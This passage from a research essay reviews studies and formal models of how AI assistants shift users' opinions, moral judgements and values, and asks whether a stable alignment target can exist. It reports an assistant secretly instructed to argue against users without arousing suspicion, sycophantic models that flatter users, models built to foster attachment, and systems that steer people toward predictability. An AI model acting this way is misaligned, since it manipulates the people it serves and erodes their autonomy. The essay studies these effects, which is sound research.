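Most of the studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. If views follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 puts the average person in the treated group ahead of 58% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.5 puts that person ahead of 69%.

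### One conversation about one issue

Early experiments showed that language models could change people's opinions. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with the help of a model that favoured one side of a policy issue, and the writers' views moved towards that side. Costello and colleagues (2024) used short dialogues with a model to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Tomašev and colleagues report that belief in the theories fell by 20% on average and that the effect lasted at least two months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine such trials, in which the average reduction in belief was 0.45 standard deviations.

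These changes are large and lasting, but they are changes in belief. Costello's participants may have cared about the same things before and after the study. If so, a target based on what people would want with accurate beliefs would not need revising.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters on 30 political issues. When GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had adults in the UK exchange two to ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. With GPT-4o, the conversations were 41% more persuasive than a single written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' immediate effect remained, which is striking for such a short exchange.

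### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues instead studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to the commercial ones and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the assistant to spend eight weeks arguing against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant for the same period, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

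The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was building up.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. The mentions were also weak. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't move any further.

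The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last seven days. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because participants' own use of the assistant determined which group they were in.

For political attitudes over a couple of months, then, a fixed target looks like a fair approximation. This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of votes by editing a chatbot's instructions. But it is hard to apply to Alice, because people rarely bring up politics when they ask a chatbot for help, and Alice's assistant deals with food every time she orders dinner. An assistant that handles part of a person's life could influence that part in nearly every conversation.

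A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to her situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented either a favourable view or a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. When the conversation was directly about the subject, the effect was about five times that of the hidden persuasion.

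An average can also hide large changes in a few people. A mean shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that about one person in thirty moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. The difference matters more for a personal assistant than for an election campaign, because the assistant's target is what one particular person wants.

### Moral judgements and quarrels

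Moral judgements seem closer to values than opinions about basic income do. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral subjects.

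The persuasive chatbot raised ratings of the acts that participants had considered less serious from 3.2 to 4.4, and these ratings stood at 4.7 two weeks later. It lowered ratings of the more serious acts from 7.5 to 7.0, and these had fallen to 6.8 two weeks later. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people were unaware of the influence. But a rating of how convincing a chatbot was doesn't show whether the participant had noticed what it was trying to do.

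The design also makes the shift hard to interpret. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. The average rating in the control condition was stable, but it was about 5.5, so high and low ratings could both have moved towards the middle without changing it. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random for every scenario would have done so more convincingly. Only 47 people returned for the follow-up, and only 26 of them had scenarios in which the chatbot argued for a stricter view.

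The effect, if real, is on judgements of particular acts. Someone who becomes more tolerant of the manager may value fairness as much as before but have decided that promoting a relative is less unfair than it seemed. The chatbot's effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was also weak and inconsistent, which suggests that it did not change their general moral outlook.

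Chatbots can affect people's moral judgements even when they haven't been instructed to argue for anything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 participants discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. On seven-point scales, those with the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other participants did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better.

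It is unclear how much of this comes from flattery. A companion experiment with 804 people used invented quarrels and compared flattering answers with answers that agreed with the public consensus that the person was in the wrong, so the gap between the two groups combines the effects of praise and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by comparing a flattering model with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure exactly the same things as Cheng and colleagues, so both results can be right, but the null result is a reason not to assume that flattery alone causes the harm.

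### Weeks of advice and companionship

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 US adults over three weeks. Some were given no AI, and the rest had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Compared with the neutral version, the flattering one narrowed the gap between how inclined participants were to seek advice from close friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the AI. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations, and this difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks.

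Participants who used the flattering version were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them and showed no change in intellectual humility. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the lower satisfaction to participants feeling nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people around them. These participants may have begun to expect more from their friends, which would be close to a change in what friendship means to them. But the effect is small, and satisfaction doesn't measure how much people value friendship.

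A preference for more AI companionship is easier to measure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how warm it was, how much it talked about itself and how much interest it expressed in a bond with the user. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

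At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, participants grew sadder about each week's conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left participants 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version did not measurably improve or worsen participants' emotional or social health.

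This is one of the clearest examples of an endogenous preference in the experiments, because the product increased demand for products like it. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on this demand a month later in a separate group that had only one conversation. They also argue that developers usually collect preferences after short exchanges, when relationship-seeking models are most appealing, so the data will overstate how much people still like these models by the fourth week.

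Repeated use may change people more than personalisation does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people received relationship advice on five consecutive days from a model that either remembered their earlier conversations, had their answers to a detailed questionnaire, or had no personal information about them. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended mainly on repeated exposure, not personalisation. But all three groups used an AI, so part of the change could have come from answering the same questions every day. Akbulut and colleagues note that tailoring arguments to the listener also had only a small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

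### Measuring values directly

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closest to measuring a change of ends. Participants completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, reading short descriptions of people and saying how similar each person was to them. The researchers compared the importance each participant gave to values that serve personal interests, such as achievement, with the importance they gave to values that concern other people or the social order.

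The 200 US participants wrote advice for three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. They filled in part of the questionnaire after each dilemma. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The models' instructions were to help people think without recommending anything, and did not mention any values.

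After the conversations, participants' priorities had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal interests on a six-point scale, compared with the group that only read. This effect, 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, is as large as that of an openly persuasive conversation about politics, though these conversations weren't meant to persuade. All three models moved people in much the same direction. By the third dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI, the difference from the reading group had nearly disappeared. About two thirds of that narrowing came from the conversation groups moving back, and the rest from the reading group moving towards personal interests.

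This looks more like a change in which values were on people's minds than a change in what they valued. Rahman and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that a person's general ordering of values usually changes over years, while the values active during a particular decision vary with the situation. Talking to a thoughtful friend for ten minutes might have had the same effect, but the study had no such comparison group.

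A temporary shift can still matter if it returns whenever someone makes a decision. If Alice discusses every important choice with her assistant, her priorities could be different each time she chooses and normal the rest of the time. A questionnaire given between decisions would miss the change. This is also a problem for developers, who tend to ask for people's ratings straight after a conversation, when any temporary shift is greatest.

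Brief influences on values don't always fade so fast. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute intervention, without AI, that still had detectable effects four weeks later. But such interventions are designed to draw attention to particular values, for example by asking people to analyse their reasons for them. Nobody knows whether the effects of months of ordinary conversation with an assistant would be more like those of the 30-minute intervention or those of the ten-minute chat.

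### What real conversations show

Field data avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but changes in values are very hard to see in them. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgements to the AI, or lead the user to act in ways that didn't fit their values. For each of these, the classifiers rated the potential as severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They found moderate or severe potential of at least one kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

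They then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have taken actions they regretted or that went against their values in 0.018%. Some, for instance, had sent a partner a message written by Claude and later said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement, but they warn against treating this as evidence that none occurred, because they could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Most users who appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

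In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Similarly, when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. By contrast, participants in Velez and colleagues' hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find their assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it. Commercial pressure may therefore discourage a company from pushing a political cause but do little to discourage influence that people enjoy.

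### A trial that would settle more

The existing studies leave a gap between long use and long follow-up:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Length of AI use | Last measurement after use ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political attitudes | Short conversations | One month |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of particular acts | One session | Two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Values | About ten minutes | One task later |
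| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Political attitudes | Twelve weeks, eight with persuasion | Within days |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Choice of adviser, social satisfaction | Three weeks | At the end of use |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated use | Liking, attachment, demand for companionship | Four weeks | At the end of use |

A better trial would combine the two and measure values throughout. Researchers could randomly assign people to six months with an ordinary assistant, a more flattering one, or a service that does similar jobs without AI. A fourth group could have regular conversations with a person, to show whether any effect was specific to AI. All four groups would then stop for three months, to show whether any change in values lasted or depended on continued use of the assistant.

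Keeping people to their groups would be difficult, since anyone without an assistant could open one on their phone. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)* offers a workable model. It compared three weeks of using the companion chatbot Replika with a non-AI activity and checked every day that participants were complying. Velez and colleagues made switching to their assistant easier by letting people import settings from the one they already used.

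The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,(1-r^2)}{d^2}$$

people, where $r$ is the correlation between a person's scores at the start and the end. If $r$ is 0.8, an effect of 0.2 requires about 140 people in each group. An effect of 0.05 requires about 2,300, before allowing for anyone who drops out.

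Comparing averages could miss an assistant's influence, because there is no reason to expect an ordinary assistant to push everyone the same way. Suppose half its users come to value achievement more by 0.5 standard deviations, and the other half come to value it less by the same amount. The average change is zero, but the variance of people's individual changes would be 0.25 higher than in the comparison group, if the assistant's effect is unrelated to ordinary fluctuations in people's answers. Researchers could look for this extra variance even when the averages are identical.

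People would need to report their values themselves, in questionnaires or to human interviewers. If the assistant wrote summaries of their values, it could influence the measurement as well as the person, as the AI portraits in Yun and colleagues' study did. Researchers could add reports from friends and choices with real stakes, such as how participants divide a sum of money between themselves and a charity. If Alice says she cares about her health as much as ever but has stopped going to the doctor, the questionnaire may have missed a change in how much she cares.

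Finally, researchers could measure whether people endorse the change. After the three months without the assistant, they could show participants their answers from before and after, explain what the assistant was designed to do, and ask whether they were glad of the difference. A changed person's approval is weak evidence by itself, as Bob's case showed, so researchers should also ask everyone at the start which changes they would welcome and which they would want prevented. They could also include a few false records and reveal them afterwards, because Wu's participants often defended choices they had never made. If people endorse invented changes as readily as real ones, their endorsement means little.

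Different results would favour different targets. If people's values barely changed, or changed back during the break, developers could reasonably use a record of those values made before people had the assistant. If the changes lasted and people had said in advance that they would welcome them, a target that followed the new values would be easier to defend. Lasting changes that people had asked to prevent would be a reason to limit the system's influence, even if most participants were happy with the result.

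A null result would not rule out every effect. Adults who take part in a nine-month trial have already formed most of their values, so the trial couldn't show what happens to someone who has talked to an assistant since the age of six. The comparison group would also live among people who use AI every day. If AI had changed those people's views, the comparison group's views might change too, and the trial would then underestimate the effect.

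## Whether small influences add up to lock-in

An influence too small to notice in a two-month trial could still matter if it recurs for years. Suppose that an assistant pushes someone's view by $d$ each week, and that a fraction $c$ of the existing shift carries over to the next week. The total shift $x$ then follows

$$x_{t+1} = c\,x_t + d.$$

With an invented push of 0.01 standard deviations a week, the carry-over makes an enormous difference:

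| Carry-over $c$ | Shift after one year | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Stays at 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | Levels off at 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.52 | Keeps growing at the same rate |
| 1.05 | 2.3 | Grows faster and faster |

Pushes in random directions mostly cancel. Even if they never faded, the typical shift after a year would be only 0.07.

If about 40% of a conversation's effect lasts from one month to the next, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the combined effect of one such conversation every month would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of the first. But the participants talked to a model that stayed the same, whereas developers retrain models on people's shifted judgments, which could make more of the effect last.

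### An assistant that trails its user

Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. They represent a user's values by $V$, the assistant's estimate of those values by $M$, and the values that would serve the user best in present circumstances by $E$. These best values drift as circumstances change, for example as a population ages. Leaving out the influence of friends and small random changes, the equations are

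$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M).$$

The user learns from experience at rate $w$, which pulls $V$ towards $E$. The assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$ and pulls the user towards it with strength $\alpha$. The estimate is an average of the user's past values, so the assistant always pulls the user back towards those values.

Suppose that $E$ moves by $v$ at every step. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant keeps up only if it trails the user by $v/\lambda$. The user keeps up only if the forward pull of experience exceeds the assistant's backward pull by $v$:

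$$w(E - V) - \alpha\frac{v}{\lambda} = v, \quad\text{so}\quad E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, users lag by 20 steps of drift without AI influence, by 40 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and by 120 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag at $\alpha = 0.5$ would fall to 40 steps.

The lag doesn't keep growing, and if circumstances stop changing, users catch up completely. But friends can't remove the lag when everyone faces the same changes, because they all lag in the same direction and averaging their views doesn't reduce it.

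### Shocks and misplaced trust

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in $E$, like those a technological breakthrough might cause. After a shift of 0.8 units, populations under stronger AI influence took longer to regain 90% of their earlier utility, which depends on how close people's values and their assistants' estimates are to $E$. In another run, $E$ shifted by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. The population with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while the one with $\alpha = 0.5$, which they describe as trapped, was still far behind at the end.

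The two equations suggest that it was mostly just slow:

| Strength of AI influence, $\alpha$ | Lag under steady drift, in steps | Share of a shock still to make up after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Under 1% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 37% |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of a single shock always dies away in their basic model. Lock-in here means that people recover slowly, which is still serious if another shock arrives before they have finished recovering.

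Users may not notice the delay. In the model, the chance that someone hands a task to the assistant is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert V - M\rVert^2)$, with $\gamma$ normally set to 5. This chance depends on how well the assistant matches the user, not on whether either suits the circumstances. Under steady drift, the gap between user and assistant is $v/\lambda$ whatever the value of $\alpha$, so someone who lags by 120 steps gets no more warning than someone who lags by 40.

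Sycophancy hides the mismatch further. Tomašev and colleagues multiply the exponent by $1 - s$, where $s$ measures how sycophantic the assistant is. With a gap of 0.5, people hand over 29% of tasks to an assistant with $s = 0$, but 78% if $s$ is 0.8. They conclude that sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape. In their equations, however, $\alpha$ doesn't depend on how much people use the assistant, so sycophancy leads people to delegate more to an outdated assistant without slowing the change in their own values. If influence did depend on use, people who noticed a mismatch would use the assistant less and adapt faster, and sycophancy would prevent this.

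### If the assistant pulled in another direction

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift, less AI influence is always better. This follows from their assumption that an assistant can only pull people towards their past. If it instead helped people understand how their circumstances had changed, its influence $\alpha$ would add to the rate $w$ at which they learn from experience, and the lag would be $1/(w + \alpha)$ steps. With $w = 0.05$, an influence of 0.1 would cut the lag from 20 steps to about 7.

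Evidence is mixed on which way real assistants influence people. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models spend ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the position the conversation had reached, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test complied every time.

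In a separate experiment with scripted replies, Yang had 60 people ask for a letter cancelling an investment and gave them one that only suspended it. Three quarters sent the letter, including 11 people who still said they wanted to cancel. Some assistants can therefore hold people to an earlier decision, but models differ too much for a single value of $\alpha$ to describe them all. Sycophantic assistants may instead follow whatever the user said last. Yang measured what people did, not whether their values changed.

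Small influences could also push people toward developers' values. In one extension, Tomašev and colleagues let a fixed set of developer-defined values pull on every assistant's estimate. Suppose that the best values for two separate groups are +1 and −1, the developer's values are 0, and the assistants give equal weight to the user and the developer. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike the lag, this effect remains when circumstances stop changing.

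AI can also alter what people hear from one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) starts from a standard model in which people combine their original opinion with the opinions around them, and adds an AI system that changes opinions as they pass between people. If the system shifts every message one point in the same direction on a 100-point scale, and people give half the weight to their original opinion, the average opinion ends up one point from where it started. If they give it only a tenth, the average moves nine points, because the system adds its shift again each time people pass the opinion on. These small influences add up, but the total levels off because people keep giving some weight to their original opinions.

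### If AI changed the environment too

The second assumption is that $E$ is the right destination and that AI doesn't affect it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish healthy change from harmful change. If society were drifting towards contempt for human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values would protect them.

They partly relax the assumption by letting institutions follow people's average values at a rate $\kappa$. If outside forces alone would move $E$ at speed $v$, its actual speed becomes

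$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.05$ and the other values as before, society without AI influence changes at half the speed of the outside drift. This falls to a third if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a seventh if it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". The slowdown would be hard to detect by comparing people with their surroundings, because the surroundings slow down too. The gap between them grows only from 10 steps of the outside drift to 13 and then 17.

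AI can also affect what people learn about their circumstances. In a further extension of the model, part of what users take to be the state of the world is the assistant's estimate of their values. If the estimate makes up half of it, the lag at $\alpha = 0.1$ rises from 40 steps to 90. As the share approaches 100%, the lag grows without limit, which is much closer to permanent lock-in than anything in the basic model.

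### Hearing one's own views back

Qiu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which even small influences can compound. In their formal model, one AI system and $n$ people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, the system and each person take a new, imperfect measurement. The people also tell the system what they believe and how sure they are, and the system combines their beliefs and reports the result. The people mistake this report for independent evidence, so they count their own earlier beliefs twice.

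Let $a$ be the weight that the system gives to each person's belief, and $b$ the weight that each person gives to the system's. A round trip from the people to the system and back multiplies their confidence by $nab$. If this is below 1, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while a person's own measurements add only a fixed amount in each round. New evidence soon makes almost no difference, and the group is left with the errors in its earliest measurements. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several values. Beliefs converged on the truth at 0.9, and on a false value in every run at 1.1. (The theorem as printed refers to people's private estimates, which would approach the truth anyway, but the proof concerns their combined beliefs.)

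Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. They add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the system averages people's opinions, so that $a = 1/n$, lock-in requires $b > 1$, which means people would have to trust the system more than themselves. That much trust seems plausible for medical facts but less so for what someone cares about.

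The mechanism could work even if questions about values have no true answer, because people could still become more confident in a shared view each time they heard it repeated back to them. The users in Tomašev and colleagues' model have values but no degree of confidence in them, so confidence can't build up. Much of the difference between the two models is whether people's views become harder to change when an AI system repeats them.

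Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano opinions from a Reddit debating forum and had them repeatedly consult an "authority", another copy that summarised the whole group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts, which made agreement likely from the start. The move to an extreme is more surprising, since simple averaging would have left a balanced group in the middle, but it may reflect the biases of the one model used for every agent.

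Their test on real data used WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity also turned downwards at all three model updates they could examine, though not on every measure of diversity. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

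Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for, and someone who asks about fewer moral topics may not have changed their mind about any of them.

### Loops in recommender systems

Researchers had already found compounding in models of recommender systems. The simulations in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assume that clicking on an item strengthens a user's interest in it and ignoring it weakens that interest. Users who are more interested click more, so their interest keeps growing. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps reappearing eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. This happens even with random recommendations, and a recommender can only speed it up or slow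 it down. Their remedy is to keep adding new items so that no item has to appear too often.

The loop also affects what the system learns. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated repeated rounds of recommendations, in which recommenders amplified existing biases, more strongly for women, who were a minority in the data. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues studied a more realistic recommender, in which a reaction to one item also predicts reactions to similar ones. They proved that it has no stable resting point if users drift towards what they already like. The proof assumes this drift and doesn't show that real users behave this way.

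Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook users who often saw borderline nudity, with 37,000 people in each group. They made such videos less likely to appear for one group. That group saw progressively less of this content, and its members' likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment shows that a company can weaken a feedback loop without losing engagement. It doesn't show that the loop had changed anyone's tastes, and the rise in interactions suggests that some of these users had not come to want what the system kept showing them.

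Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West discuss a similar gap between models and behaviour in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations are led to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content, but records of real users suggest that most people reach such content in other ways, such as through other websites. Real users can ignore a recommendation, and a system that learns from them may then stop making it.

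Chatbots could still behave differently. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) hypothesizes that they may strengthen the feedback loop, because they can rewrite an argument to suit the user's latest reply instead of choosing from existing items. It does not measure this effect.

### Data that could settle the question

A long trial that compared people with and without an assistant could also estimate the carry-over, if researchers measured values at equal intervals. The influence is levelling off if the gap between the groups grows by less each time, and compounding if it grows by more. Two measurements can't distinguish these cases, so a trial needs at least three, and preferably many more.

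Such a trial would still leave out the retraining part of the loop. To include it, a developer could randomly assign separate communities, such as towns or schools, to two groups and give both groups new models on the same dates. One group's models would be trained on its own users' recent judgments, and the other's on judgments from people who had rarely used AI. Both groups would get general improvements at the same time, which would avoid the main weakness of the WildChat test. If the difference in values between the groups grew with each new version, retraining would be compounding the influence.

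Researchers should measure both what people value and how firmly they hold those values. They could then give both groups the same new experience or information, such as a series of meetings with people affected by a local policy. On Tomašev and colleagues' account, people under stronger AI influence would respond late but eventually catch up. On Qiu and colleagues' account, they might hardly respond at all, because they would have grown more confident with each version of the AI.

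## Whether a target can be defined if no values precede technology

Long trials could show how far AI systems move people's values and whether the changes compound. They would not answer someone who thinks that the idea of a target is confused from the start. If humans and technologies form each other, as Simondon and Stiegler held, a sceptic can argue as follows:

1. An alignment target must be independent of the system that developers judge by it. Otherwise the system could meet the target by changing it.
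2. People's values are not independent of technology, which helped to form them.
3. Therefore no set of human values can be an alignment target.

If the argument worked, it would rule out much more than the fixed-preference view, because an idealised Alice, a limit on influence and a standard of legitimate change all rely on values that somebody formed while living with technology. But it works only if "independent" means the same thing in both premises, which is doubtful.

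### Which kinds of dependence matter

Values that depend causally on something can still be a fair standard for judging it, just as a judge who went to a state school can rule against the state. Causal dependence is a reason to check a judgment against other sources, but not enough to reject it.

Dependence is constitutive when one thing is part of what makes another thing what it is. Nobody could value fine piano playing in a world without pianos. Yet a pianist can hear that a particular piano is out of tune, because her standard depends on pianos in general, not on that one.

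The demand for independence is justified in a narrower case, where the system's own output is the standard. Suppose Alice's assistant marks healthy meals in green, and after some years she means nothing more by "healthy" than "marked in green". By her standard, the assistant can no longer make a mistake. A dietitian could still point out that the green meals were raising her blood pressure, but no similar test could show that an assistant was wrong about what makes a good friend.

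The claim that technology helped to form people's values is much broader. Pavanini, who thinks technology made humans what they are, distinguishes the influence of particular devices from that of technology in general. One researcher might study how microwaves changed eating habits, and another how cooking changed human digestion over many generations. Even if cooking did shape Alice's digestion, it doesn't follow that her assistant gave her the concern for health she had before she started using it.

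This reply depends on what counts as one system. Suppose a company releases a new version of Alice's assistant every six months. Her values at each release predate the new version, so the company could truthfully say that the new version had no part in forming them, even if the previous nine did. It would be fairer to count the whole series as one system. If rival companies train their assistants on similar data, it may be fairer still to include those assistants too. Someone who has used such assistants since early childhood may then have few values formed independently of the system by which to judge it.

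### Comparing one technological setting with another

The sceptic can make a similar objection to baselines. Carroll and colleagues say that any claim of influence must specify what the influence is relative to, and they use the inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. But without her assistant, Alice would still have a phone, a search engine, printed recipes and a supermarket that chooses what to put at eye level. The inaction baseline is therefore another technological setting. It can't show what Alice would value if no technology had ever affected her, and if Stiegler is right, no such Alice exists.

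For many purposes, developers don't need to compare users with someone whose values technology has never shaped. Medical researchers often compare a new drug with the standard treatment rather than with no treatment, and still learn what difference the new drug makes. Similarly, a developer may find that people with the assistant care less about their health than similar people with only a search engine. That is useful to know about the assistant, even if the search engine had already affected how much people cared.

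Relative baselines are less reliable over a long series of releases. Suppose a developer lets each version lower users' concern for health by at most half a point on a ten-point scale, compared with the previous version. Ten releases could all pass while users' concern fell from 8 to 3. The developer could guard against this by also comparing each version with the oldest baseline, though after several years it would be hard to separate the assistants' effect from everything else that had changed.

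It also helps to use several baselines. If Alice would have kept to her diet with a rival's assistant, with a search engine, and with only her sister to ask, but gives it up with this assistant, then this assistant is probably responsible. None of those settings is free of technology, but it would be odd for all of them to mislead in the same direction. If she would have kept to the diet in some settings and dropped it in others, the comparisons still show how the assistant differs from each, but not which setting reveals what she really values.

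### Predictions that change what they predict

Even if an AI system shapes the values it serves, a target might still match the values that result. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a closely related problem: predictions that influence what they predict, which it calls performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. It calls a model optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when each is tested on the data that result from its own use.

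They illustrate the difference with a biased coin that responds to forecasts. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the optimal forecast, the one with the lowest average squared error, is about 83%. Although this forecast is less accurate, since the true chance is then only 77%, a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, so the squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183.

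The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two ways to reduce error, learning and steering. A platform can learn what its users like, or it can steer them towards liking something else. *Performative Power* (2022) adds that a firm can do better by steering people towards more predictable behaviour. The optimal model is therefore a poor guide to a good alignment target. For example, an assistant that turned Alice into someone who ate a burger every night would predict her dinner almost perfectly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. These methods are useful for forecasting traffic, but when a model predicts what people value, they could reward it for steering those people.

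Stability is closer to what an alignment target needs. By analogy, a target is self-consistent if it matches the values people have once they have lived with a system built to that target. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell a 1950s argument by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, which implies that self-consistent targets exist under a mild condition, namely that a small change in the target never makes people's values jump. If the possible targets run along the bottom of a square and the values they would lead to run up the side, the graph is then an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. It must cross or touch the diagonal on which the target and the values are equal.

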